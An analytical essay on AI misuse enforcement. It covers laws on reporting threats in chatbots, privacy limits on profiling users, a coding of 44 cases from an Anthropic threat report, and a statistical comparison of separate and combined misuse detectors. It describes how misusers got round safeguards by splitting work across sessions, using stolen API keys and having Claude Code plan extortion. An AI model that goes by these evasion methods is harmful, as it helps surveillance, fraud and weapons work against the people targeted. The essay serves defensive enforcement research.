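The law does not always divide conduct by type of harm. Article 18 of the DSA requires a hosting service to promptly inform the police or judicial authorities when it has information that makes it suspect a crime that threatens someone's life or safety, whether the crime has happened, is under way or is likely to happen. The regulation's introductory text gives child sexual abuse, human trafficking and terrorism as examples, which most companies would split between at least two teams. Article 18 does not cover most fraud and hacking, because they don't threaten anyone's life or safety.

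Article 18 applies to chatbots only if they count as hosting services. The DSA defines hosting as storing information that a user provides, at the user's request. Uploaded files and the user's side of a saved conversation fit this definition fairly well, but the model's answers fit it badly because the company's own system produces them. A company could also argue that people use a chatbot to get answers and that storage is incidental. Article 18 is more naturally read as covering a chatbot company for the material it stores for its users, though the wording is open to dispute. A company would be unwise to rely on that dispute to ignore a credible murder plan.

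Canada's Parliament is considering Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act, which was written with chatbots in mind. The government introduced it in June 2026, four months after a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, by someone who had used ChatGPT. By early December, a House of Commons committee had one day of public testimony left and was due to consider amendments in the new year, according to MediaPolicy.ca's *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (2026).

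The bill contains its own taxonomy of misuse. It targets seven kinds of harmful content, including content that incites violence, terrorist or violent extremist content, and content that sexually victimises a child (Government of Canada, 2026). Fraud and hacking are not among them. Social media services would have to block access to only two of the seven: sexual content that victimises children or survivors, and intimate images shared without consent. This would give companies another reason to treat CSAM separately.

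Its emergency rule for chatbots works differently. *Safe Social Media Act Tabled in the House of Commons*, by McNaughton, Kalinoski and colleagues, describes a single duty that covers users who express suicidal thoughts, an intention to harm themselves, or an intention to harm or kill someone else. The chatbot service must direct all of these users to a crisis service where they can reach a person. DLA Piper's *An overview of Canada's Safe Social Media Act (Bill C-34)* (2026) adds that the service must interrupt the conversation immediately. A company that sent suicidal users to one team and violent users to another would need both teams to follow the same procedure.

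JURIST's *Canada moves to regulate social media and AI chatbots* (2026) reports that the bill would require chatbot companies to disclose their criteria and processes for notifying police about users who pose a risk to others. The new regulator could also issue guidance on when to contact the police, according to the law firm network GALA. The bill does not oblige companies to call the police, so each would still choose its own threshold for referral, but the public could see what it had chosen.

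In September, British Columbia's attorney general asked the federal government to change the Criminal Code to make AI companies accountable (The Canadian Press, *B.C. attorney general seeks Criminal Code change after Tumbler Ridge AI chat*, 2026). A few days later, Prime Minister Mark Carney said Parliament would address AI safety in the autumn, but Karadeglija could not tell whether he meant C-34 or a separate law (*Parliament to address AI safety, Carney says after Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT reports*, 2026). *Should AI Companies Be Compelled to Report Violent Threats?*, from the Canadian think tank CIGI, reports that supporters of a reporting duty think profit-making companies shouldn't decide alone when to report threats. Emily Laidlaw, who studies cybersecurity law at the University of Calgary, thinks a reporting law is possible but told The Canadian Press that reporting every suspicion is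 "just not workable" (*Why forcing AI firms to report online threats may not be simple*, 2026).

US state legislatures had around 100 chatbot bills in 2026, of which 16 became law, according to the Virginia Division of Legislative Services' *AI Chatbots* (2026). *What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) compares twelve states' laws on companion chatbots. All twelve require companies to detect suicidal users and refer them to help, and several extend this to other dangers. Connecticut and Rhode Island, for example, include harm to others or imminent violence, according to MultiState's *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws*. Under these protocols, companies direct users to a crisis service rather than report them to the police. A bill described in a California State Assembly committee analysis would go further by stopping the chatbot's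 replies until a human moderator had reviewed a credible crisis in context.

U.S. Representative Nathaniel Moran of Texas introduced the AI Incident Reporting Act in July. The bill would require AI companies to report certain dangerous incidents to the Commerce Department within seven days, PYMNTS reported. One example is a model that tries to evade human oversight, so the bill seems aimed more at dangerous models than at dangerous users.

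American courts might create a duty before legislators do. In *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), California's highest court held that therapists whose patient poses a serious danger to someone must take reasonable steps to protect that person. Lawfare asks what should happen when the warning signs appear in a chatbot conversation instead. One difficulty, according to Fortune (2026), is that Tarasoff's killer had named her as a potential victim, while people who talk about violence with a chatbot often name nobody.

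These rules and proposals weaken the claim that the law requires companies to handle each harm separately, but they give little support to the idea of combining weak signals. Article 18 and the crisis rules apply when a company learns something serious, such as a stated plan to kill. A specialised team can comply if its members recognise a threat to life and know whom to tell. According to the DSA's introductory text, Article 18 gives companies no legal basis for profiling users to look for possible crimes.

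### What a combined profile reveals

A man might ask a chatbot about child custody in March, sleeping pills in April and hunting rifles in May. A reviewer who reads all three conversations may suspect that he is planning to kill his family, but he may just be a divorced man who sleeps badly and likes hunting. A reviewer who reads only the question about rifles would have no reason to learn about the divorce and much less reason to suspect him.

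An American appeals court made a similar argument about police surveillance in *United States v. Maynard* (2010), where police had tracked a suspect's car by GPS for a month. Anyone on the street could have seen a single trip, but the court reasoned that the whole month revealed far more, including habits that no passer-by would have discovered. Chat logs can reveal more still, because people tell chatbots what they think as well as where they go. The Logic, reporting on Canada's plans, notes that regulating chatbots means dealing with much more intimate and private content than regulating social media does.

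The principle of purpose limitation in European data protection law addresses this danger. Under Article 5 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), an organisation must collect personal data for specified, explicit and legitimate purposes, and must not then use the data in ways that are incompatible with those purposes. If it wants to use the data for a new purpose without the person's consent or a specific law that allows it, it must consider the factors listed in Article 6. These include how closely the new purpose is linked to the old one, the context in which the data were collected, how sensitive they are, how the new use could affect the person, and what safeguards are in place.

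An AI company collects a customer's payment card number to charge them. Checking that number against card numbers used by banned scammers is a new but closely related use, and preventing fraud is a legitimate interest according to the GDPR's introductory text. Scanning the same customer's conversations about depression for signs of extremism would be harder to justify, because the data are more sensitive and the consequences of a mistake are worse.

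Purpose limitation doesn't require a company to organise its work by harm category, but a purpose can be too vague to count. In 2013 the EU's data protection authorities, acting together as the Article 29 Working Party, gave "IT-security purposes" as an example of a phrase that would usually be too general without more detail. "Preventing misuse" sounds just as general, so it may not be enough for a company to say that it collects all its safety data for that one purpose and can therefore move a file from the fraud team to the child safety team. In practice, a company that wants to combine its records would have to explain which ones and why, and combine only what it needs.

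The Justice Centre for Constitutional Freedoms, a Canadian civil-liberties group, argues that unclear obligations and penalties of up to 3 percent of global revenue would push AI companies to monitor more conversations and disclose more of them to the police. It makes this argument in *Bill C-34's AI provisions put privacy and access to information at risk*, a commentary published in The Epoch Times and on the group's website. The group objects to monitoring whether or not companies combine harm categories. But a company that feared punishment for missing something would have a strong reason to combine them, and each report to the police could then contain much more about the person.

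Osler's *Bill C-34 at a glance* notes that the bill would not require companies to search proactively for harmful content, although regulations could require technology that stops people uploading CSAM. Section 2258A doesn't require American providers to monitor users either, partly for constitutional reasons. If the government ordered companies to search, courts might treat them as government agents and apply the limits on police searches to them. Department of Justice Canada's *Bill C-34* (2026) likewise lists protection against unreasonable search among the rights the bill could affect.

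### How much privacy separation protects

Separating harm categories protects privacy less than it might seem to. The company holds all the conversations, whichever team reads them. If the man's question about rifles goes to one queue and his question about pills to another, two strangers may read his private messages instead of one. Both could also open the rest of his account unless the company's software stops them, and separate categories don't restrict access by themselves.

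More context can also show that a user is harmless. Someone who asks how to poison a dinner guest without leaving a trace looks dangerous until the reviewer finds forty earlier conversations about a detective novel the user is writing. A reviewer who sees only the flagged message has to guess. Privacy and fairness conflict here, because the reviewer can learn about the novel only by reading more of the user's conversations.

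The point at which a company starts to look across categories also matters. The romance scammer's privacy is a poor reason for the fraud analyst to stop reading. The company has already confirmed serious harm, has only one account to examine, and can record why it looked further. Under the GDPR's test, the link between the original purpose and the new one would be close. Scoring every user for every harm and adding up the results is much harder to defend, because it means profiling people whom the company has no particular reason to suspect.

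Some misuse may be impossible to detect without that kind of profiling. The person asking about the politician's route and the crowd barrier never gives any single team enough reason to review the account. A company could limit the intrusion by combining signals only for threats to life, or by having software compare the scores and show a reviewer only those cases that reach a high threshold. Software would still assess everyone, including the divorced man who likes hunting.

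## How often misusers cross harm categories

The case for scoring every user for every harm is stronger if many misusers cross harm categories. No AI company has published the share who do. The nearest thing to a sample is Anthropic's September 2026 threat report. It describes 44 cases, counting SenseTime and MiniMax, two Chinese AI companies that share a heading, as separate cases. Anthropic did not count how many of these actors crossed categories, so the count below is this report's own.

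### Coding the 44 cases

An actor counts as hybrid here if Anthropic describes their conduct in at least two of its seven harm areas. The conduct in the second area has to be a separate activity that the company could have written up as its own case. A case is doubtful if the second harm was only a means to the first, if one activity fits two headings, if Anthropic gives little detail, or if someone else may have been responsible.

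The methods actors used to get access to Claude don't count as fraud here. Many of these actors hid their location or used stolen keys, and distillation usually depends on thousands of accounts opened with false identities or stolen cards. Counting these methods would make nearly every distillation case hybrid by definition.

| Anthropic's heading | Cases | Hybrid | Doubtful | One area only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
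| Cyber operations | 6 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Influence operations | 9 | 3 | 2 | 4 |
| Surveillance | 10 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Conventional weapons | 6 | 0 | 1 | 5 |
| Biological misuse | 5 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| Scams and fraud | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Distillation | 7 | 0 | 2 | 5 |
| Total | 44 | 11 | 10 | 23 |

On the strict count, 11 of the 44 actors (25 percent) were hybrid. Including all the doubtful cases raises the total to 21 (48 percent). The GTG numbers in the next table are Anthropic's labels for the groups it tracks.

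| Clear hybrid | Filed under | Also | Conduct in the second area |
|---|---|---|---|
| GTG-50014, suspected ShinyHunters affiliates | Cyber | Fraud | Ran a shop for stolen payment cards |
| GTG-50020, Russian-speaking extortionist | Cyber | Fraud | Used bots to open verified accounts on exchanges and marketplaces |
| GTG-50021, Russian and Ukrainian speakers | Cyber | Fraud | Sold "Claude" access that led to a different model |
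| GTG-50029, French-speaking hacktivist | Cyber | Surveillance | Built a search engine for looking up a political movement's supporters |
| GTG-04001, Russian operation in the Central African Republic | Influence | Surveillance | Tracked opposition politicians |
| GTG-84002, operation linked to the United Arab Emirates | Influence | Surveillance | Compiled personal files on European lawmakers and journalists |
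| GTG-84006, Iranian opposition network | Influence | Surveillance | Profiled people inside Iran, including their arrest histories |
| GTG-54009, surveillance vendor | Surveillance | Influence | Created more than 255 fake accounts |
| GTG-14010, China-based operation against Uyghurs | Surveillance | Influence | Planned a bot campaign against journalists |
| GTG-30004, Iran-linked actor | Surveillance | Cyber | Modified and disguised a password-stealing tool |
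| GTG-30005, Iran-linked actor | Surveillance | Weapons | Compiled targeting handbooks on US naval forces |

Other people could reasonably code some of these cases differently. Three of the doubtful ones involve hacking to watch people. The Russian spies in GTG-20006 exported former Ukrainian officials' WhatsApp messages and got into private camera streams, which is surveillance but was also the purpose of their hacking. GTG-30006 built software that recorded victims' keystrokes and screens. Anthropic filed that case under surveillance, although almost all of the work was malware. In GTG-34007, one of two linked Iranian units built a malicious browser extension to harvest identities, and a separate actor based alongside one of them cloned writers' voices for propaganda.

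In four more cases, the second activity is thin or ambiguous. The hackers in GTG-10007 also ran 13 AI agents that collected mostly public military and policy material. GTG-84005, a Turkish company's platform for manipulating elections, profiled Malaysian voters by constituency. GTG-34001, a set of Iranian propaganda operations, kept lists of officials and opposition figures, but Anthropic hardly describes the lists. The contractor in GTG-14022 rewrote foreign news to suit the Chinese government, apparently only for officials to read.

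How to classify the last three depends on what counts as fraud. A Russian procurement manager (GTG-27006) hid the real customers from suppliers. Moonshot and DeepSeek passed some customers' requests to Claude while letting those customers believe they were using the companies' own models. GTG-50021 did something similar in reverse, and it counts as a clear hybrid only because Anthropic calls the business fraudulent. Reclassifying it would leave ten clear hybrids.

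How the harm areas are divided affects the number of hybrids more than any single case does. Five of the 11 clear hybrids combine surveillance with influence operations, which is unsurprising because a government that wants to discredit its critics first has to find them. One of Anthropic's advertised analyst jobs already covers both areas, and if the company treated them as one, only six hybrids would remain. Three other hybrids combine cyber operations with fraud. Anthropic advertises separate analyst jobs for those areas, so these cases might more easily fall between teams.

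None of the seven areas covers child sexual abuse or violent extremism, so the count doesn't measure how often a romance scammer also plans to blackmail a child, or how often users of AI models mix extremism and abuse as the Com networks do. Child protection specialists worry most about these combinations, and Anthropic's cases contain no evidence about them.

### Four hybrid actors in detail

In June 2026, Anthropic banned an account (GTG-54009) whose user worked for, or on behalf of, S2T Unlocking Cyberspace, which appears to be an Israeli-Singaporean intelligence vendor. The user gave Claude social media posts in batches of about 25 and asked for each author's location, political leaning and demographic group, with confidence ratings. The six groups included clerical, military and diaspora. The resulting briefings, in formal Arabic, resembled government documents and recommended counternarratives.

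The same actor was building a stock of more than 255 fake accounts and had Claude write posts in Persian, Arabic, English and German for invented people on both sides of Iranian politics. This looks like preparation for an influence operation, but the accounts may have been meant for surveillance. In 2023 the journalism network Forbidden Stories described a leaked S2T brochure that offered fake accounts as a way to enter private WhatsApp and Telegram groups and collect lists of their members.

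Anthropic decided that the conduct broke its rules on both surveillance and coordinated fake accounts. It caught the operation at the pilot stage and found no evidence of later stages against real targets. An influence analyst who saw only the personas might well have taken them for ordinary propaganda. The demographic sorting makes the more sinister explanation plausible, so in this case examining the two activities together would help an analyst understand the purpose of each, as well as identify more violations.

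GTG-14010 was a Chinese operation against Uyghurs in Syria, some of whom had joined the new Syrian army. The operator had collected messages from more than 100 WhatsApp groups and dozens of Telegram channels, and used Claude to turn them into profiles that listed who was short of money, separated from family or losing faith in the cause. The profiles also listed who still had relatives in Xinjiang, the Uyghurs' home region in China, because Chinese security services could pressure those relatives.

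The operator then tried to recruit people who might have access to the Uyghur units, offering to pay them for reports. Claude drafted messages in Syrian Arabic, translated the replies as they arrived and played an expert who checked whether the deception was convincing. Meanwhile, the operator planned to silence journalists in the Uyghur diaspora by mass-reporting their accounts and targeting them with bots. The operator also drafted bids to sell surveillance systems to Chinese government clients. Claude declined several requests, including some for covert interrogation and for large numbers of fake personas.

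Recruiting informants doesn't really fit any of Anthropic's seven areas. The company classified it as surveillance, presumably because the profiles came first. OpenAI's "virtual targeting" case was a milder version, in which a supposed consulting firm offered US officials paid work. An influence team that investigated GTG-14010 because of the bots might have stopped a smear campaign but missed the attempt to recruit spies.

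The actor in GTG-30005 used a single account for two very different projects. One was a set of handbooks recommending how to target US naval forces. The user built software to track ships' positions from public information, and gathered transponder identifiers, scripts for querying satellite images and a list of US personnel taken from photograph captions. The user also had Claude catalogue known weaknesses in the ships' satellite terminals and other onboard systems. The other project was software for the Iranian state, including parts of a domestic surveillance platform that combined number-plate recognition with the interception of mobile phone identifiers. The user also analysed the membership of a private 244-member Telegram group.

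This is the easiest kind of hybrid for a company to catch, because nobody has to connect one account to another. A naval specialist and a surveillance specialist would each have had a reason to ban the user, and either could have found the other project by reading more of the account. If only one of them had looked, the ban would still have stopped both projects on that account, but the company would have known less about whom to warn and what to look for if the user came back.

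The ShinyHunters case, GTG-50014, is harder. ShinyHunters is a criminal collective known for stealing data and demanding money not to leak it. One suspected affiliate, a French speaker with the alias "frkoo", downloaded 1.8 million Android apps, took them apart and searched the code for passwords and keys developers had left in it. frkoo used these credentials, along with others stolen from the code-sharing site GitHub, to carry out most of the break-ins that Anthropic confirmed. frkoo also ran a shop that sold stolen payment cards with the cardholders' personal details and a map of their addresses. The shop's web address imitated that of the French national police.

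Members of the group also stole their victims' keys to AI models. They used one key for about three weeks to attack other organisations, and frkoo kept working on the card shop during that time. Anthropic warns that misuse through a stolen key appears to come from the key's rightful owner. A reviewer who followed the usual advice to read the whole account could therefore find two kinds of crime mixed in with a respectable company's ordinary work, and would first have to work out that more than one party was using the key.

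Anthropic grouped several apparently separate affiliates under GTG-50014 because their methods and aims matched. The case is a clear hybrid even if each affiliate counts as a separate actor, because frkoo both broke into systems and sold stolen cards. Another attacker in the group claimed to have collected bug bounties (rewards for reporting security flaws) of $2,000 and $5,000 from two companies it had also extorted.

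### Cases from other reports

The widest range of conduct in any of these reports comes from one ChatGPT account that OpenAI described in February 2026 and filed under covert influence. Its user, who was linked to Chinese law enforcement, wrote about "cyber special operations" against critics of the government, mentioned more than 100 tactics, and claimed that the operations employed 300 people in one province. Operators profiled dissidents, hacked their livestreams and sent one target terrorist images. They circulated a fake obituary and gravestone photographs for an activist who was alive. Some posed as US immigration officials to warn a dissident, and others forged US county court documents to try to get a social media account removed.

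Under Anthropic's headings, this case would count as influence, surveillance and cyber operations at once. But ChatGPT had little to do with most of it. The user mainly asked it to edit status reports, and it refused to help plan a campaign against Sanae Takaichi, now Japan's prime minister. The campaign apparently went ahead without it. A classifier looking for hacking or stalking in progress could have missed this user, an official who was mostly editing reports. OpenAI learned about the other conduct because investigators read the reports and then looked for matching activity elsewhere online. They found some, including the obituary and an obscure hashtag about Takaichi, but could not verify everything the user claimed.

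OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (June 2026) describes two smaller clusters of accounts. Users in one cluster posed as Americans worried that data centres were raising electricity prices. They also tried to harass Chinese dissidents, including Li Ying, whom the "cyber special operations" had also targeted. Under Anthropic's seven headings, these users would probably count as specialists in influence operations, because harassment has no heading of its own.

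Users in the other cluster wrote comments and ordered cartoons about US tariffs and technology, and they too harassed dissidents. They crossed from influence into surveillance when they asked ChatGPT to propose a system that would scrape the posts of "key persons", download their videos and send warnings about them. ChatGPT gave only about 500 words of general advice on storing and managing data, and did not explain how to collect it.

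An operation can be elaborate and still stay within one harm category. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes accounts that promoted the International Burke Institute, a supposed think tank with an Israeli address. Its website ranked countries by "sovereignty" in a way that flattered Russia. Of 36 articles OpenAI checked, 34 came from elsewhere on the internet, some under the wrong author's name. The operators also produced material for Telegram channels aimed at several countries. OpenAI reports no hacking, fraud or surveillance, so an influence team could have handled everything it found.

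Extortion is harder to classify. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (August 2025) describes a criminal who used Claude Code, the company's programming tool, against at least 17 organisations, including healthcare providers and emergency services. Claude helped break into networks and steal data, then analysed the victims' finances and suggested how much to demand. In the ransom notes, the criminal demanded between $75,000 and $500,000 in bitcoin. Claude also drew up "profit plans" that included selling the data or blackmailing individuals named in it.

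A bank's fraud department might call this extortion financial crime, while Anthropic treats it as a cyber case. Under the rule used above, it would be a doubtful example of crossing categories at most, because the theft and the ransom demand were parts of one scheme. The same 2025 report puts a store for stolen payment cards in a separate fraud section, but a year later frkoo's card shop appeared in a cyber case. Anthropic responded to the extortion partly by starting to build a classifier for that specific type of activity. In effect, it created a narrower category for a crime that straddled two, which is sensible if other criminals copy the method but won't help much if the next criminal combines different crimes.

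### Why a quarter is not a base rate

The share of hybrid actors among all people who misuse Claude could be very different from a quarter, because Anthropic chose its most notable and novel cases and could choose only from actors it had caught.

The odds that a published actor is hybrid equal the true odds multiplied by two factors: how much more likely hybrids are than other misusers to be caught, and how much more likely they are to be published once caught. Suppose 5 percent of misusers are hybrid, which is odds of 1 to 19. If hybrids are twice as likely to be caught and three times as likely to be published once caught, the published odds are 6 to 19. Hybrids would then make up 24 percent of published actors, which is close to the strict count.

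If hybrids are instead only half as likely to be caught, because their conduct stays below every threshold, and the company publishes their cases at the same rate as anyone else's, the true share would have to be 40 percent to produce a published share of 25 percent. Both sets of multipliers are invented, but nothing in the threat reports rules out either one.

Counts based on people who were caught are probably distorted in both directions. They may overstate how often misusers cross categories, because someone who commits two kinds of harm gives the company two chances to notice, and an operation with several parts makes a better case study. Investigators also read the accounts of notable actors much more closely than those of an ordinary spammer, so they are more likely to discover a second harm. The counts may also understate crossing because they leave out the hybrid actors that separate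 classifiers miss, who matter most to the argument for actor-level review.

The headings don't show how the company divided the work either. Anthropic filed GTG-30005 under surveillance, but it also recognised the naval targeting, because its published account describes it. Anthropic noticed both harms in all 11 clear hybrid cases, so none of them can be an example of a company that banned an actor for one harm and never learned of the other. Anthropic may have known of only one harm at first in some cases, but it rarely explains which activity it noticed first or how long it took to find the second.

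In one biology case, a classifier blocked every request for help with a grant application to make the chikungunya virus more transmissible. Investigators still looked further because of the research and the military institute involved, and found a platform that gave dozens of life scientists covert access to Claude. People who favour organising enforcement around actors want this kind of follow-up, although here it began with a detector for a single harm.

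Anthropic has published one much larger set of cases. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) analysed 832 accounts that the company banned between March 2025 and March 2026. They matched each account's activity to MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of attackers' methods, and recorded 13,873 observations. Of these actors, 560 had used AI to develop malware, while only 54 had used it to move between computers inside a victim's network. The median actor used 16 techniques.

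This data cannot show how many of the 832 also committed fraud or spied on dissidents. Anthropic had banned all of them for cyber violations, and the researchers picked accounts with enough detail to match to the catalogue. The catalogue has no entry for a romance scam or a network of fake news sites, so an account holder who ran both a botnet and a romance scam would appear only as a hacker. To estimate the hybrid share even among hackers, someone would have to reread the same accounts for every other harm.

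Guru and colleagues gave each actor a risk score and found that it correlated only weakly (0.27) with the number of techniques the actor used. The most dangerous actor in the data, a group that ran an espionage campaign largely through Claude Code, used 30 techniques, but dozens of medium-risk actors each used about as many. The group stood out because the AI carried out long sequences of steps by itself. Using many techniques is different from causing many kinds of harm, so the result doesn't settle whether hybrid actors are more dangerous than specialists, but a company shouldn't assume that they are.

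A proper base rate requires a population chosen before anyone knows what its members did. Anthropic came close to this in biology when it searched 30 days of activity associated with institutions of adversarial states and found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. It did not report whether the same institutions were involved in hacking or surveillance.

Other evidence in the report suggests that investigators who review everything an actor does will often find legal work alongside the misuse. Of nine accounts belonging to a Russian group that was building software for attack drones, eight contained only ordinary freelance work. A Kenyan who wrote fake grassroots posts about politics used the same template to advertise shops.

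### Specialists and generalists in ordinary crime

Police and criminologists have studied for decades whether offenders specialise, and they have much better samples. Their findings differ between organised groups and individuals.

Europol's *Decoding the EU's most threatening criminal networks* (2024) covers 821 networks with more than 25,000 members. Europol found that these networks usually concentrate on one main criminal business and that truly mixed ones are the exception. Half of the networks were involved in drug trafficking, 36 percent dealt only in drugs, and another 15 percent dealt only in fraud. They probably specialise because, as in legal business, suppliers, customers and know-how don't transfer easily from one trade to another, such as from cocaine to fake investments.

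The figures also have selection problems. Police forces supplied the data, so the figures cover only networks the police already knew about and considered especially threatening. A drugs squad may also learn more about a gang's drug dealing than about its other income. And a network with one main business can commit other crimes to support it. Many of the networks used violence or corruption, which Europol treats as ways of running the business. A company that gave violence its own harm category would count many of the same networks as hybrid.

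Individuals are much less specialised. *Delinquency in a Birth Cohort* (Wolfgang, Figlio and Sellin, 1972) followed 9,945 boys born in 1945 who grew up in Philadelphia. Police records showed that 3,475 of them had been in trouble at least once. Among repeat offenders, the type of one offence poorly predicted the type of the next. A boy who stole something might next get into a fight or damage property.

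*Specialization in Juvenile Court Careers* (Farrington, Snyder and Finnegan, 1988) similarly found some specialisation, but much more versatility, in the records of nearly 70,000 young offenders in the United States. Both studies are a limited guide to AI misuse because they concern teenagers, many of whom acted on impulse over several years, while an AI company may see an adult professional for a few weeks. A person has more chances to do something different over a longer period, so a company that deletes its records quickly will tend to see specialists even where there are none.

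A study of sexual offenders may be the most useful comparison for AI companies. In *Sex Offenders: Specialists, Generalists—or Both?* (2000), Soothill, Francis and colleagues examined the criminal histories of about 6,000 men convicted of sexual offences in England and Wales in 1973. Many also had convictions for ordinary crimes such as theft, but within sexual offending they tended to repeat the same kind of offence. The same man could therefore look like a specialist or a generalist, depending on whether a detective considered only his sexual crimes or his whole record.

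## What separate detectors miss, and what combined ones miss

A company that adds up the scores from its separate detectors will catch some hybrid actors it now misses. Unless it accepts more false alarms, it will also miss some specialists it now catches. Whether the trade is worthwhile depends mostly on how many misusers are hybrid and how widely they spread their misuse across categories.

### An invented example with four detectors

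In this invented example, a company scores every account with four detectors, one each for fraud, cyber operations, surveillance and violence. On each detector, harmless accounts' scores follow a normal distribution with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A harmless account's four scores are independent of one another. The company has enough reviewers to handle false flags on 1 in 1,000 harmless accounts.

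If the detectors work separately, they have to share that allowance, so each can wrongly flag only about 1 account in 4,000. That requires a threshold of about 3.48. The company could instead add the four scores and divide by 2. The sum of four independent scores has a standard deviation of 2, so harmless accounts' results would again follow the N(0,1) curve. This single test can use the whole allowance, which lowers the threshold to 3.09.

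The hybrid actor resembles the user who asked about a politician's route, a staff pass and a crowd barrier, and averages 1.5 on each of the four detectors. The specialist, a fraudster, averages 3 on the fraud detector and 0 on the others. They are equally unusual overall, in that the squares of each actor's average scores add up to 9. Their scores vary around these averages with a standard deviation of 1.

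A separate detector catches the hybrid only when the hybrid's score is at least 1.98 above its average, which happens 2.4 percent of the time. The chance that at least one of the four detectors catches it is 1 − 0.976⁴, or about 9 percent. The hybrid's combined score averages (4 × 1.5) / 2 = 3, just below the combined detector's threshold, so that detector catches it 46 percent of the time.

For the specialist, by contrast, separate detectors work better than the combined score. The fraud detector's threshold is only 0.48 above the fraudster's average score, and the four separate detectors catch the fraudster 32 percent of the time. The combined score averages only 3 / 2 = 1.5, because three uninformative scores dilute the informative one, and it catches the fraudster 6 percent of the time.

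The company can also run both tests and give each half of the allowance, which raises the thresholds to 3.66 and 3.29.

| Method | Hybrids caught | Specialists caught |
|---|---|---|
| Four separate detectors | 9% | 32% |
| Sum of the scores | 46% | 6% |
| Both, with half the allowance each | At least 39% | At least 25% |

If h is the share of misusers who are hybrid, separate detectors catch 0.092h + 0.316(1 − h) of all misusers, and the sum catches 0.464h + 0.056(1 − h). The sum catches more only when h is above about 0.41, so a company should keep its separate detectors if hybrids make up a smaller share than that.

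Running both tests becomes worthwhile at a much lower share of hybrids. Compared with separate detectors alone, it catches at least 29.4 more of every 100 hybrids and misses at most 6.2 more of every 100 specialists. It therefore catches more actors overall once hybrids exceed 6.2 / (6.2 + 29.4), or about 17 percent, of all actors. The threshold may be lower, since each test will catch a few actors that the other misses. If the true share were the quarter found among Anthropic's published cases, the company should add the sum to its detectors but not rely on it alone.

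But real hybrids may not spread their conduct so evenly. The 11 clear hybrids in Anthropic's September report each crossed two harm areas, not four. An actor who averages 2.12 on two detectors and 0 on the others is as unusual overall as the first two actors, but separate detectors and the sum of all four scores each catch about 17 percent of such actors. Adding the scores for each of the six possible pairs of detectors would catch at least 28 percent with no more false flags, though, like the full sum, it would do worse than separate detectors on specialists. A company may therefore gain more from learning which harms tend to go together than from adding all the scores.

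### Related scores and rare misuse

Real detectors are unlikely to be independent. A crime novelist who asks about fraud, stalking and murder may score high on several of them for innocent reasons, as may a security researcher or content moderator. High totals then become more common among harmless accounts, so the company has to raise the threshold for the sum. If every pair of scores has a correlation of 0.2, among both misusers and harmless users, the sum catches 24 percent of the four-category hybrids, compared with 46 percent if the scores are independent. At a correlation of 0.5 it catches 12 percent, not much better than the 8 percent that separate detectors catch.

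Correlation also gives the company another reason to share scores between detectors. The novelist scores high on everything, while the fraudster scores high only on fraud. If the company compares each score with what the other three would predict, at a correlation of 0.5 it can catch at least 62 percent of specialists, about twice as many as before. But the hybrid's scores resemble the novelist's, so this test almost always misses the hybrid. Sharing scores therefore doesn't necessarily help catch hybrids. It depends on how the company uses them.

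Misuse is also rare. Suppose that 100 of a million accounts belong to misusers and that a quarter of the misusers are hybrid. Separate detectors would catch about 26 of the 100, the sum about 16, and both tests together at least 28. Each method would also flag about 1,000 harmless accounts, so about 97 percent of its flags would be wrong. The company could send the flagged accounts to reviewers but could hardly ban them automatically. Tightening the allowance to 1 harmless account in 100,000 would cut the false flags to about 10, but the separate detectors would then catch only four or five misusers.

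When misusers are rare, the break-even shares don't change, because they depend only on the mix of hybrids and specialists among misusers. But reviewers' time becomes scarce, so a company that combines detectors without hiring more reviewers has to give up some other kind of detection.

### Few strong signals or many weak ones

*Higher criticism for detecting sparse heterogeneous mixtures* (Donoho and Jin, 2004) studies a general statistical version of this problem, in which a small fraction of many independent tests may contain a real signal. One example is the early detection of a biological attack, when a few places report slightly more of some symptom than usual but none reports an alarming number.

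Separate detectors look only at the highest score, which works as well as any method when signals are very few and strong. Other methods can do far better when signals are weaker and more numerous. Adding up all the scores has the opposite weakness, because random variation in the total hides a handful of signals. Roughly, among 10,000 tests, the highest score is the best place to look if fewer than about 10 contain a signal, and the total becomes useful only when more than about 100 do.

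Donoho and Jin recommend a method that works in both ranges and in between. They call it higher criticism, a name they took from the statistician John Tukey, who told a story about a young psychologist. The psychologist had run 250 tests and was proud that 11 were significant at the 5 percent level, until a senior colleague pointed out that chance alone would produce about 12.5. Higher criticism makes the same comparison at many levels. For each level α, it calculates

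√n × (share of tests significant at α − α) / √(α(1 − α)),

where n is the number of tests, and then takes the largest result. With enough tests, this detects signals wherever an ideal method could that knew in advance how many there were and how strong. Some signals are so rare and faint that no method can find them.

Four detectors are far too few for these results to apply directly. The results are a closer match for a single account with hundreds of conversations, a few of them slightly suspicious. But those conversations aren't independent, because a novelist, for example, may return to the same fictional murder every day for months. *Higher Criticism for Large-Scale Inference, Especially for Rare and Weak Effects* (2014) cites later versions of the method for correlated data.

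### Uneven safeguards at Anthropic

AI companies have trouble detecting misuse when the signals are faint and spread over many conversations. Claude refused nine of ten openly malicious requests from GTG-30006, the Iranian malware developer, but Anthropic found that its safeguards performed "less consistently" when the actor split the work into smaller pieces. A group in Yemen that was developing guided missiles (GTG-87001) also divided its work between sessions, and the safeguards blocked many, but not all, of its requests. The missile group's work all belonged to one misuse category, so conduct can stay below a detection threshold even when it doesn't span categories.

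The dating-app case, GTG-15001, is harder still to detect one conversation at a time. In two weeks, a Chinese app studio had Claude play more than 4,700 invented people in conversations with at least 25,000 users who had been told they would meet humans. According to Anthropic, each exchange looked like ordinary role-play and revealed neither the deception nor the money-making. A better fraud classifier would have found little in any single exchange, but thousands of similar characters run by the same customer should have looked odd to anyone who saw them together.

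Claude refused explicit requests for profiling and propaganda from two linked Iranian units (GTG-34007), but Anthropic's safeguards let through many requests to build surveillance software. If the same accounts made both kinds of request, the refused ones were already a clear warning, and Anthropic could have used them to look more closely at the programming work without having to combine weak scores.

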